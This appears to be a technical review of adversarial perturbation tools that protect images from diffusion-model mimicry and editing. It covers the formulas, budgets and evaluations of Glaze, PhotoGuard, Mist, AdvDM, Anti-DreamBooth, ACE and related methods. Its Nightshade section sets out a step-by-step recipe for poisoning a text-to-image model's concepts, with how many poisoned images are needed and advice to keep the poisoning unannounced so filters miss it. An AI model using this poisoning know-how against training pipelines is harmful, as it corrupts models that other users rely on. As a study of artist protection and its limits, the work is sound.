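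PhotoGuard, Mist and Nightshade also move a picture's encoding towards that of a target picture. The table compares their purposes, targets and default budgets.

| Tool | What it is meant to disrupt | Target picture | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Copying one artist's style by fine-tuning | The same artwork in another style | LPIPS of 0.05 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder version) | Editing a photo with a generator | A plain grey picture | 16/255 per pixel value |
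| Mist | Copying a style, and editing | A repeated "MIST" logo | 17/255 per pixel value |
| Nightshade | What a model learns about a concept, such as "dog" | A picture of another concept | LPIPS of 0.07 |

### How Glaze computes its perturbation

Glaze needs the artist's pictures, an image encoder E and a program for style transfer, which redraws a picture in another style but keeps its content. Stable Diffusion can provide both the encoder and the style transfer. The procedure has three steps:

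1. Choose a target style T. Glaze encodes a few pictures in each of 1,119 candidate styles, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet", and calculates the average encoding for each style. It does the same for the artist's own pictures and ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's average. It then picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. For each artwork x, make a copy x_T in the target style. The copy shows the same subject in the same place.
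3. Find the perturbation δ that solves

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_T)‖² + α · max( LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0 )

The first term pulls the encoding of the artwork towards that of the copy. The second is zero while the visible change stays within the budget p and grows once the change exceeds it. The number α sets how heavily the excess counts. LowKey instead penalizes every visible change. Glaze runs 500 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. These took 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

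The target style has to differ enough from the artist's own for people to notice the change in the imitations. Many people can't tell Fauvism from Impressionism, so moving an Impressionist painting towards Fauvism might have no visible effect. Shan and colleagues also advise artists to use the same target style for all their work, so that the perturbations reinforce one another.

The styled copy lets the optimizer target style without a mathematical definition of it. Nobody has such a definition, and nobody knows which numbers in a latent represent style. Those numbers probably also vary between styles, since Impressionism depends more on colour and Cubism more on shape. Because x and x_T have the same content, their encodings differ mostly in style, so the optimizer can target style by moving the image's encoding towards that of x_T.

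### Why fine-tuning then learns the wrong style

During fine-tuning, the denoiser trains on latents instead of pixels, and a protected picture's latent lies closer to that of the copy in style T. The caption still describes the picture correctly, for example "mountain range by" followed by the artist's name. Shan and colleagues found that this was true even when a program wrote the captions, probably because Glaze mainly changes style and the program describes content.

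The denoiser therefore learns to associate the artist's name with latents in the wrong style. When the imitator uses the name in a prompt, the denoiser produces such a latent, and the decoder turns it into a picture in or near style T.

The perturbation doesn't have to move the encoding all the way to the target style. A generator's output is continuous, so even a partial shift changes the style of the result, whereas a face recognition system returns a name, which often stays the same after a small shift in the embedding. Shan and colleagues expected a mixture of two styles to look incoherent, like a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, and so to be of little use to an imitator. This is their main reason for expecting Glaze to survive countermeasures that defeat Fawkes and LowKey. By the same argument, a very small shift would leave the imitation nearly intact.

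### How artists judged Glaze

Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results because success at copying a style is subjective. They surveyed 1,156 members of the artist community, reached through professional groups, and 151 of them took part in a longer follow-up study.

To find out how much visible change artists would accept, a survey showed each participant three random pairs of original and protected artworks and asked whether they would post the protected version instead of the original. At a perturbation budget of p = 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. Lowering the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%. At 0.2, where anyone can see the perturbation, 32.8% were still willing. Many participants explained that losing their style would be worse, and more than 80% said they already posted their work with watermarks or at reduced resolution.

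The imitations came from two openly available generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega. Four living artists provided 26 to 34 unpublished pictures each, and the researchers added 30 pictures from each of 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned the generators on 80% of an artist's pictures for 3,000 steps, then generated new pictures from the captions of the remaining 20%. For 13 of the artists, survey participants compared four imitations with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The protection success rate is the share of participants who rated it "successful" or "very successful".

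With Stable Diffusion and a perturbation budget of p = 0.05, the rate was 93.3%, compared with 4.6% when the imitator had trained on unprotected pictures. Quadrupling the budget to 0.2 raised the rate only to 96.1%. As an automatic check, CLIP sorted the imitations into 40 genres. The artist's genre was missing from CLIP's top three guesses for 96.0% of the imitations with Glaze and 2.4% without it.

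The success rate stayed high in harder tests:

- When only a quarter of the training pictures were protected, it was 87.2%.
- When the artist and the imitator used different image encoders, it was above 90.2%.
- On scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the researchers did not know, it was above 92.1%.

The result for partial protection is surprising, because a generator that simply reproduced its training mix would make most of its pictures in the artist's true style. Unlearnable examples did much worse in a comparable situation, because classifiers learned the protected classes from the unprotected images. Shan and colleagues explain that even some protected training data shifts the style noticeably. The result may also be due to the question they asked, since participants rated whether the protection had succeeded and counted poor-quality imitations as successes. Hönig and colleagues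 later asked people which of two imitations fitted the artist's style better, which is a stricter test because a damaged picture can still show the style.

Participants may also have wanted Glaze to work, since 97% of those surveyed expected AI to reduce some artists' job security. But they rarely called the protection successful when none had been applied, so this bias can't explain most of the difference.

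### The countermeasures in the original tests

Shan and colleagues also tested Glaze against imitators who know how it works and have the same image encoder. Glaze's success rate stayed above 87.4% when the imitator added random noise to the protected pictures or compressed them as JPEGs, because training on degraded pictures produces degraded imitations. It stayed above 85.3% when the imitator cleaned up the imitations afterwards with a denoising or upscaling program. The later noisy upscaling method cleans the training pictures before fine-tuning, and the makers changed Glaze in version 2.1 to resist it.

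An imitator can also adapt the retraining method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used against face protection, by running Glaze on many public artworks and training the encoder to give the original and protected versions the same encoding. This changes the encoder so much that the imitator also has to retrain the decoder and the generator. In the Glaze paper's test, the resulting imitations showed less of the target style, but their quality fell, and Glaze's success rate stayed above 88.7%.

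Trying to detect and discard protected pictures also worked badly. Given 20 known originals by an artist, a detector found fewer than 53% of the protected pictures, and fewer than 65% of the pictures it flagged were protected. Detectors for protected faces had reached 99.8%, but they were trained on examples of the protection, while this one had seen only unprotected art. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector trained on Glaze's output would work.

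A mimic could also generate many imitations and keep the best. Among 100 pictures generated per prompt with different random seeds, CLIP classified at least one as belonging to the artist's genre only 4.3% of the time. More than 94.1% of the artists who rated these pictures still considered the protection successful.

### What the makers of Glaze warn about

Shan and colleagues released Glaze for free in March 2023, and artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June. The researchers warned that a future method might undo the protection, leaving every picture posted before then exposed. They also noted that established artists are harder to protect, because an imitator can train on pictures downloaded before Glaze existed. Newer artists may be better off. Of the artists with work online, more than 40% expected pictures posted within the next year to make up over a fifth of their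 total.

The University of Chicago adds on its website for Glaze that the perturbation is more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and that the tool does little or nothing for styles a base model has already learned, such as Impressionism, Van Gogh's or that of the game Genshin Impact. The 93.3% success rate that the paper reports for historical artists comes from a test in which the imitators fine-tuned on protected pictures. Someone who wants a Van Gogh can skip fine-tuning and prompt the base model, which Glaze can't affect.

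The same website says that screenshots, cropping, compression, smoothing and added noise don't break Glaze, but it also lists two known methods that attack the protection by processing the pictures. The claim is therefore more reliable for simple edits than for processing in general. The makers keep Glaze's code secret to make it harder for opponents to adapt.

### PhotoGuard: making a photo look grey to an editor

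*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different misuse, in which someone downloads a photo and edits it with an image generator. For example, they might turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding photo. Nobody trains a model on the photo, so protecting it this way is evasion, not poisoning.

The encoder version of their tool, PhotoGuard, solves

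minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_grey)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each changing a pixel value by at most 2/255. To the encoder, the protected photo then resembles a plain grey picture, and the generator has little of the original to build on. The calculation requires no prompt and no denoising, so the owner doesn't have to guess which edit somebody will request.

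Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results from protected and unprotected photos. The FID between the two sets was 130.6, versus 82.6 when they added random noise of the same strength instead. For each photo, they looked for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected version. Reusing the seed isolates the effect of the perturbation, but it doesn't test the protection against an editor who tries many seeds on the protected photo and keeps the best result.

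The generator still follows the prompt, so the edited tennis photo showed two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. A second version of PhotoGuard therefore targets the finished edit instead of the encoding, which raised the FID to 167.6. It has to calculate gradients through repeated denoising, and even a data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory could handle only a few of the steps. *MIRAGE* (2026) says later work concentrated on latent diffusion models and their encoders because of these computing demands.

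The PhotoGuard paper warns that cropping, rotating or filtering a protected photo may remove the effect, and that no perturbation will transfer perfectly to future models. It proposes that the companies that develop generators provide the protection themselves. They could then train each new model to react to the old perturbations, so that photos protected today would stay protected. This would work only for models whose developers take part. *MIRAGE* adds that most of the powerful editors are now accessible only as online services, so a photo's owner can't calculate gradients for them.

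PhotoGuard's grey target seems to be a poor choice for protecting style. Shan and colleagues tested a version that pushes the artwork's encoding towards zero, and it did worse than the adapted Fawkes. They argue that this version, like Fawkes, is designed to change everything in the picture at once.

### Mist: one perturbation for several ways of copying

An artist doesn't know whether an imitator will use DreamBooth, textual inversion or direct editing, and these methods change different parts of a generator. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, therefore combined two losses:

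maximize w · average of ‖e − ê(zₜ, t)‖² − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖

The first term is the denoiser's own training loss on the protected picture. Raising it makes the picture hard for the denoiser to process. The second term is an encoder loss like PhotoGuard's, with a target picture y. The weight w is 10,000 by default. Mist takes 100 steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 1/255, within a budget of 17/255. It recalculates the encoder term each time it draws a noise level.

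To compare the two losses, Liang and Wu personalized Stable Diffusion on Van Gogh's paintings and generated 50 pictures for each setting. They repeated the test after cutting 64 pixels from every side of the paintings and enlarging them to their original size. The table shows the FID between the generated pictures and the originals. Higher values mean better protection.

| Protection | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped |
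|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 274 | 280 | 238 | 281 |
| Encoder loss only | 393 | 354 | 419 | 303 |
| Denoiser loss only | 376 | 267 | 466 | 351 |
| Both, default weight | 445 | 340 | 371 | 278 |

The denoiser loss worked best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. It worked less well against DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser, and in that case cropping removed its effect entirely. The encoder loss held up better against DreamBooth because that method doesn't normally retrain the encoder. Liang and Wu suggest that developers avoid retraining the encoder because this could disturb the latents the rest of the model depends on.

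The combined loss was meant to work in every setting, but it didn't clearly do so. Against textual inversion, it did worse than either loss alone, and after cropping its FID was no higher than for unprotected paintings. Some protection probably remained after cropping, because the share of generated pictures that look like plausible members of the original set still fell from 100% to 44%. Changing the weight didn't produce a consistent trend, and Liang and Wu suggest that the two losses may interfere with each other. FID values from 50 pictures are imprecise, and Van Gogh's style was already familiar to the model.

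Liang and Wu also visually compared Mist with random noise and with Glaze at a high intensity, limited to 20/255, and report that only Mist was still effective after cropping. However, their table shows less favourable results for the default setting under textual inversion.

Liang and Wu then compared four targets for the encoder loss under DreamBooth. A black picture gave the lowest FID, 326. A high-contrast photograph of a building gave the highest, 498, but this fell to 321 after cropping. The densely repeated Mist logo gave 393 before cropping and 354 after, which makes it the most durable target. They suspect that repeated patterns survive cropping better because of their frequency content, but call for larger tests.

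Glaze tries to make the imitator's model learn another plausible style, while Mist targets a logo unrelated to the artwork and tends to leave disturbing patterns in the imitations. *DCT-Shield* (2025) reports that people have also used Mist against unwanted edits. The same paper describes EditShield, which needs no target and pushes a photo's encoding away from the original.

### Nightshade: corrupting a concept for every user

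Glaze affects models fine-tuned on one artist's pictures, while Nightshade targets companies that collect pictures from the web to train a base model. If enough pictures of dogs carry the right perturbation, the model learns to associate "dog" with something that looks like a cat, and produces that for anyone who asks for a dog.

This is possible because only a small fraction of a base model's training pictures concern any particular concept. Base models train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) note that conventional poisoning often requires nearly 20% of the whole training set. But in a set of about 600 million captioned pictures, they found that more than 92% of concepts were each named in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures. To corrupt one concept, the poisoned pictures have to compete only with pictures of that concept and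 of closely related things.

The simplest method is to pair captions about dogs with ordinary pictures of cats. On SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, this had a clear effect with 1,000 such pairs but not with 500. Anyone who looks at the data can also spot the mismatch. Nightshade hides the cat in a perturbation and makes each picture count for more:

1. Collect captioned pictures of dogs, and rank the captions by how close their text embeddings are to that of the word "dog". Take a random sample from the 5,000 closest.
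2. Have a generator draw typical cats from a prompt such as "a photo of a cat". These are the target pictures, which the paper calls anchors.
3. Perturb each dog picture so that its encoding approaches that of one of the cats. The formula is the same as for Glaze, with the cat in place of the styled copy and an LPIPS budget of 0.07.
4. Publish the perturbed dog with its original caption.

Steps 1 and 2 make the poisoned examples consistent. Pictures of cats from the web vary in pose, background and lighting, and their captions often mention other things, so the changes they cause in the model's weights partly cancel. Generated cats look more alike, so their changes cancel less. As with the linear classifier, 100 equal changes in the same direction add up to 100 times the size of one, while 100 in random directions typically add up to about 10 times.

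Artists apply Nightshade to their own pictures. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells them to name the main subject of each picture in a single word, because the tool poisons only one concept per image. The word should also appear in the caption or alternative text, so that a company's scraper collects it with the picture. The effect is strongest when all pictures of a concept move towards the same target, for example every car towards a cow. The guide advises against announcing that a picture is poisoned, since this would make the picture easy to filter out. It also recommends that artists who use both tools apply Nightshade before Glaze, and says that the two interfere with each other somewhat. Nightshade alone isn't designed to hide an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work.

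### How many poisoned pictures it takes

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three were existing models, including SDXL, which they continued training on 100,000 clean pictures each plus the poisoned ones. The tests covered 121 concepts, both objects and art styles.

Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what SDXL drew for a prompt. The Blaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models* describes an example in which 50 poisoned pictures made Stable Diffusion draw dogs with too many limbs and cartoonish faces, and 300 made it draw dogs that looked like cats. The success rate was lower, but still above 70%, when the perturbations were computed with a different model from the one trained on the pictures.

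These small numbers partly reflect the small training sets. If 0.04% of captions name a concept, it appears about 40 times in 100,000 pictures, so 100 poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones. A company that trains from scratch on 600 million pictures would have up to 240,000 clean examples of it. In the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate grew with the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was about 2% of it. At that ratio, 240,000 clean pictures would require about 4,800 poisoned ones. This is far fewer than 20% of the whole set, but far more than one artist is likely to have, so Nightshade depends on many people poisoning the same concept in the same direction.

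The damage also spreads to related words, because a text encoder gives them similar embeddings. After Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept in SDXL with 200 pictures, the attack succeeded on 96% of the pictures generated for that concept, 94% of those for its closest neighbours and 5% of those for distant concepts. A company therefore can't protect its users by blocking the poisoned word. Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons and of a castle from *The Lord of the Rings*, so the damage can spread even between prompts that don't use similar words.

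When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts at once, the whole model deteriorated. SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, worse than that of an image generator from 2017, and its pictures no longer matched even prompts unrelated to the poisoned concepts. Separate groups of artists could therefore, in principle, damage a model without agreeing on one concept, though each concept would still need enough poisoned pictures.

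Shan and colleagues also tried several ways of filtering the training data. Discarding the pictures with the highest training loss removed many clean pictures as well. Checking whether captions matched their pictures caught simple mislabelled pairs much more reliably than Nightshade's pairs, because the visible content of a Nightshade picture agrees with its caption. Replacing the captions with automatically generated ones didn't solve the problem either. Unlike these filters, the later detector LightShed was trained on examples of Nightshade. It recognized the protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge.

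### Whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial model

All of these experiments used models that the researchers had trained or updated themselves. They show that Nightshade can work if the poisoned pictures reach the training set, but not that it has damaged any commercial model in use. Showing that would require knowing how many poisoned pictures a company collected, how many its filters removed, and how the model would have performed without the ones the filters missed. Companies rarely publish this information. The Blaze also reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago group with Heather Zheng, acknowledged that it would be difficult to seriously damage larger models trained on billions of pictures.

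In a statement quoted by DailyAI, the makers say their goal is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until buying licences becomes a realistic alternative, not to cause damage. Shan similarly told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI*, that artists can't stop a large company from taking their work, but that the risk of poison gives the company a reason to cooperate with them. This works if a company finds that checking or replacing suspicious pictures costs more than paying for clean ones. A cheap and accurate detector would therefore undermine the deterrent even if every undetected picture worked as intended.

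## Protection that disrupts denoising and fine-tuning

Glaze and Nightshade compute their perturbations using only the image encoder. A second family of protections also runs the denoiser and changes the image so that the denoiser estimates the noise badly. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, AdvDM. Mist later used AdvDM's loss as one of the two parts of its own loss.

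### Raising the denoiser's error

A diffusion model implicitly assigns a probability to every picture. Liang and colleagues wanted to make the probability of the protected picture as low as possible, so that the model would treat it as unlike any real image. Nobody can calculate this probability directly, because it depends on every path by which noise could have destroyed the picture. But the training loss is an upper bound on its negative logarithm, so AdvDM raises the loss instead:

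maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average over t and e of ‖e − ê(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where zₜ is the encoding of x + δ with noise e added at level t. A high upper bound doesn't prove that the probability is low, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

Averaging over all noise levels would take too long, so AdvDM draws one noise level and one noise sample at each step of projected gradient descent and uses the gradient for that draw. Over 40 steps, the random differences between draws partly average out.

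Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM against textual inversion on groups of five photographs. For photographs of aeroplanes, a perturbation budget of 2/255 left the FID of the generated images at 54, while 8/255 raised it to 186 and 32/255 to 240. At 8/255, ten steps gave an FID of 123 and 1,000 steps gave 212, but 1,000 steps took 26 times as long as 40 steps.

### Why fine-tuning can cancel the perturbation

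DreamBooth and LoRA fine-tune the denoiser on the protected pictures, lowering the same loss that the perturbation raised. Enough training may undo that increase. The protection then works only if a model that fits the protected pictures draws the real subject badly.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this as a problem with two levels:

maximize over δ the loss L(θ\*, x), where θ\* minimizes the DreamBooth loss on x + δ

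The imitator fine-tunes the model at the inner level, and the owner chooses the perturbation δ at the outer level. The outer loss uses the unperturbed picture x because the owner wants the fine-tuned model to fail on the subject's real appearance. Since x doesn't change, δ affects this loss only through the fine-tuning, and computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through every training step. Le and colleagues therefore used two approximations, both of which raise the loss on the perturbed picture instead.

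The simpler one fine-tunes a surrogate on unprotected photos of the person, then freezes it and computes the perturbation. The other keeps training the surrogate while the perturbation changes:

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on unprotected photos.
2. Use the copy to update the perturbations with projected gradient descent.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.
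4. Repeat, starting from the updated surrogate.

The surrogate in the second method is trained on perturbed pictures, as the imitator's model will be, so it should resemble that model more closely. The measured benefit was small. On the face dataset VGGFace2, a detector found no face in 7% of the images generated from unprotected photos, compared with 56% for photos protected using the frozen surrogate and 63% for those protected using the alternating one. On the face dataset CelebA-HQ, the figures were 10%, 34% and 31%.

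Forty participants also judged the results of the alternating method. For each person in VGGFace2, they counted how many of six generated images had good quality and how many showed the right person. Protection lowered the number of good-quality images from 4.72 to 0.42 and the number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16.

The protection weakened quickly when some of the training photos were unprotected. The share of images without a face fell from 63% to 50% with one unprotected photo among four, to 29% with two, and to 8% with three, which is about the same as without protection.

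### Giving every picture the same error

Perturbations that each raise the loss in a different way may offset one another during fine-tuning. As a simplified example, suppose fine-tuning can only add one constant b to the denoiser's estimates, and the errors on four protected pictures are r₁ to r₄. The training loss is the sum of (rᵢ + b)², which is lowest when b is minus the average error. If the errors are +2, −2, +2 and −2, the best b is zero and the model does not change. If they are all +1, the best b is −1. The smaller errors do more damage because the model applies this correction to every picture it generates.

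Le and colleagues suspected such a conflict and tried versions with a common target, but these did no better than leaving the photos unprotected. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, made the idea work with a method called ACE:

minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average over t and e of ‖ê(zₜ, t, c) − T‖²

ACE's target T is the latent of a high-contrast picture with a densely repeated motif, adapted from the one Mist uses. Every protected picture pushes the denoiser's estimate towards T. Like Anti-DreamBooth, ACE also fine-tunes its surrogate model while optimizing the perturbations.

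In tests with a budget of only 4/255 and LoRA fine-tuning on 20 photos per person, a detector found no face in any of the images generated from photos protected with ACE. It found no face in 33% of the images for Anti-DreamBooth and 4% for AdvDM. On paintings, Anti-DreamBooth did more damage than ACE by an automatic measure of image quality. In a survey of 1,304 artists, ACE produced the worse-looking imitation in 55% of the comparisons with Anti-DreamBooth.

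Zheng and colleagues also compared the original model's error on protected pictures with the fine-tuned model's error on clean ones. For ACE, the two errors had a cosine similarity of −0.30. The negative sign is consistent with the example, in which the fine-tuned model learns to subtract the pattern and keeps subtracting it where it isn't present. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and a similarity of −0.30 leaves much of the error unexplained.

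### Choosing the noise level

AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth draw their noise levels at random. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *SimAC* that many of these draws are wasted. When aₜ is 0.01, the latent enters zₜ at a tenth of its size, so a faint change to the picture hardly affects the loss. Wang and colleagues measured gradients close to zero at high noise levels. They add that the denoiser's errors at these levels concern the picture's broad structure, while small perturbations mostly change fine detail. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so it may still take a full step when the gradient is tiny, but that step barely raises the loss.

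SimAC searches for better noise levels before it computes the main perturbation. In each round, it draws five levels, discards the one with the smallest total gradient along with its neighbours, and updates the picture using the one with the largest. The search ends when at most 100 levels remain, or after 50 rounds. SimAC then adds a second loss that pushes the features in three late, texture-sensitive layers of the denoiser away from their original values.

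Anti-DreamBooth needed 20 rounds with SimAC to match what it achieved alone in 50. For the prompt "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror", where "sks" is the made-up name, adding SimAC raised the share of images without a detectable face from 43% to 92%. That share fell to 31% when the imitator chose a different made-up name, although the faces that did appear still looked little like the real person.

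### Skipping the denoiser's gradient

Most of the cost comes from calculating gradients through the denoiser. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is, up to a constant, a product of three factors:

(ê − e) · (∂ê/∂zₜ) · (∂zₜ/∂x)

In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) left out the middle factor, the gradient through the denoiser. Their method, called score distillation, runs the denoiser once to get its error and calculates gradients only through the encoder. This cut the time per picture from about 65 to 30 seconds and the memory from 16 to 8 GB, while weakening protection only slightly. Light edits of clean pictures had an FID of 62, compared with 252 for pictures protected with AdvDM and 243 for those protected with the faster version.

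Xue and colleagues explain that these methods mainly exploit the encoder, even though their loss measures the denoiser's error. They found that, on the same scale, the perturbation can be about ten times as large in the latent as in the pixels. When they encoded a protected picture and decoded it without using the denoiser, the result showed the same kind of damage as the edits. When they perturbed the latent directly, with nearly ten times the pixel budget, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. The two families are therefore more alike than they look from their formulas, and both depend heavily on which encoder the imitator's model uses.

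Xue and colleagues also tried perturbations that lower the loss instead of raising it. These blurred the edited pictures, and people preferred both the look of the protected pictures and the protection against editing. The method works poorly against fine-tuning. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) found in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* that LoRA reproduced faces at least as well from pictures protected this way as from clean ones.

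### Many surrogates, or one trained generator

MetaCloak, a 2024 method by Liu, Fan and colleagues, aims to keep a perturbation from overfitting to one surrogate model. It uses a form of meta-learning to optimize the perturbation across a pool of fine-tuned surrogates. It also randomly transforms the image during optimization so that the protection survives simple processing. These steps make the method very slow.

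Park and colleagues moved most of the computation into training. Their protective diffusion model (PDM) generates a perturbation for a new picture in 50 denoising steps, without optimizing anything for that picture. They first computed 10,000 perturbations with projected gradient descent and trained the model to imitate them, then trained it further with the protection loss as the reward. Before computing each reward, they compressed the protected picture as a JPEG, resized it, added random noise or left it unchanged, so the reward reflected only the protection that remained.

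The loss improves on ACE's. Let r = ê − e be the denoiser's error on the protected picture and r_T its average error on a target picture. Matching the two with a squared distance gives

‖r − r_T‖² = ‖r‖² − 2 r·r_T + ‖r_T‖²

The first term is the imitator's training loss, so minimizing the whole expression also makes the protected picture easier to learn. Park and colleagues keep only the middle term and maximize r·r_T / ‖r_T‖, the component of the error r in the direction of the target's error r_T.

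The face score is the share of images with a detectable face multiplied by their similarity to the real person. Clean photos scored 0.406. With the same target error and a budget of 12/255, the squared-distance loss lowered the score to 0.360, and the new loss lowered it to 0.069. An untargeted loss produced the largest errors but only lowered the score to 0.346. This supports Zheng and colleagues' hypothesis that a shared direction matters more than the size of the error.

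The next table shows the results when Park and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method. Style similarity is the cosine similarity between the style embeddings of generated and original artworks. It was 0.414 without protection.

| Version | Images with no detectable face | Similarity to the person | Style similarity, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41% | 0.118 | 0.145 |
| No reward stage | 21% | 0.171 | 0.270 |
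| No imitation stage | 24% | 0.175 | 0.310 |
| No processing before the reward | 28% | 0.136 | 0.173 |
| One pass instead of 50 steps | 33% | 0.138 | 0.228 |
| One fixed perturbation for all pictures | 13% | 0.222 | 0.356 |

Both training stages matter. A single perturbation for all pictures gives little protection, although this approach worked well against classifiers. The processing step matters most when the imitator compresses the pictures. After JPEG compression, the face score was 0.123 with the step and 0.209 without it, compared with 0.338 for MetaCloak, the best earlier method. No method in the study gave much protection when the imitator regenerated the pictures with another model.

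### What one protected picture costs

Park and colleagues timed each method on the same graphics card, an RTX 5090, using 512 × 512 pixel images. The times include any preparation for a new person or artist. The last column covers a larger set of artists than the previous table, and unprotected art in this set has a similarity of 0.379.

| Method | Time | Memory | Style similarity, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
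| PDM | 1.0 s | 2.8 GB | 0.156 |
| PhotoGuard (encoder version) | 4.3 s | 4.9 GB | 0.254 |
| Score distillation (lowering the loss) | 5.5 s | 4.6 GB | 0.293 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 s | 5.1 GB | 0.359 |
| Mist | 11.3 s | 5.1 GB | 0.263 |
| ACE | 33.6 s | 7.1 GB | 0.329 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 s | 14.6 GB | 0.324 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 16.5 GB | 0.330 |

Preparation accounts for 1,082 of MetaCloak's 1,667 seconds, so each additional picture by the same artist takes about 585 seconds. A portfolio of 20 pictures would take about three and a half hours, compared with 12 minutes for Anti-DreamBooth and 21 seconds for PDM. Training PDM took about 34 GPU-hours, but its makers only have to do this once.

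Among the older methods, the encoder version of PhotoGuard, run here with Mist's target picture, protected better than all the slower ones, which fits the finding that the encoder is the weak point. PDM protected much better still, but its perturbations were also among the most visible. When Park and colleagues scaled them down to about the visibility of the others, style similarity rose to 0.207, still lower than for any other method. They relied on automatic measures and asked no artists to judge the imitations.

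### Why rankings disagree

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight protections on faces from VGGFace2 and paintings from WikiArt. They used 50 people and 50 groups of paintings, each by a single artist. For each person or group, they protected four pictures at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 and fine-tuned with DreamBooth. The table gives the FID of the generated images. A higher FID means more disruption, and the highest value in each column is in bold.

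| Method | Faces, 4/255 | Faces, 16/255 | Paintings, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 270 | 403 | 379 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, frozen surrogate | 280 | 362 | 379 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating | 289 | 417 | 393 |
| MetaCloak | 275 | **449** | 395 |
| Mist | 285 | 439 | 411 |
| PhotoGuard | 266 | 422 | 406 |
| Score distillation | 277 | 443 | **414** |
| SimAC | **324** | 393 | 410 |

SimAC ranked first at the smallest perturbation budget but second to last at the largest, where MetaCloak ranked first. Other measures ranked the methods differently, and Ye and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. They also report two different FIDs for clean faces, 200 and 283, so it is unclear whether most methods gave any protection at a budget of 4/255.

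MetaCloak's ranking depends heavily on the experimental set-up. At 12/255, it had a higher FID on faces than PhotoGuard in Ye and colleagues' study but a much lower one in Park and colleagues', who fine-tuned with LoRA. FID is also a poor measure of whether an imitation keeps the artist's style, because noise or blotches raise it too. An artist can't safely choose a tool by its FID ranking without knowing how the imitator will train.

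### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

A perturbation might even help someone who edits a picture without fine-tuning a model. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, edited protected and unprotected pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how well the results matched the prompts. For ordinary photos protected with PhotoGuard, the edited protected version matched the prompt at least as well as the edited unprotected one in 54% of cases when the prompt was close to the original caption, and in 62% when it described something quite different. When the prompt asked for a famous art style, the share was 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, it was 54%. These figures use a CLIP-based score, and a second score also gave majorities in every case.

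Tang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation makes the latent noisier, so the denoiser replaces more of the picture with content that follows the prompt. Random noise had the same effect in their tests, which supports this explanation.

The result doesn't show that protection usually backfires, since the 54% for Mist and Glaze is close to an even split and includes ties. Protection can also succeed when the edit matches the prompt well. PhotoGuard is designed to separate the edit from the original photo, and a picture unrelated to that photo can still match the prompt perfectly. An editor who wants to place a real person in a false scene needs the person to stay recognizable, which these scores don't measure. But the perturbation doesn't hinder someone who only wants a picture that fits the prompt, and it may help slightly.

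## How protection holds up when the imitator uses a different model

An artist usually computes a protection on one version of Stable Diffusion, but the imitator might use another version from the same family, a generator with a different architecture, or a different personalization or editing method. Protection mostly survives a change of version but often fails on a different architecture, and its strength varies a good deal with the personalization or editing method.

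### Other versions of the same generator

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) computed six protections, including PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM, with a budget of 16/255 on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that repaints a masked part of a picture. They edited 42 pictures, mostly portraits of celebrities, with ten prompts and five masks each, for a total of 2,100 edits. They measured the damage by calculating the FID between edits of the protected pictures and the same edits of the originals.

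On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID was between 43 and 79, depending on the protection. On version 2.0, it was only 3% to 14% lower for each protection. By a pixel-level measure, four of the six protections did slightly more damage on version 2.0 than on the surrogate model used to create them.

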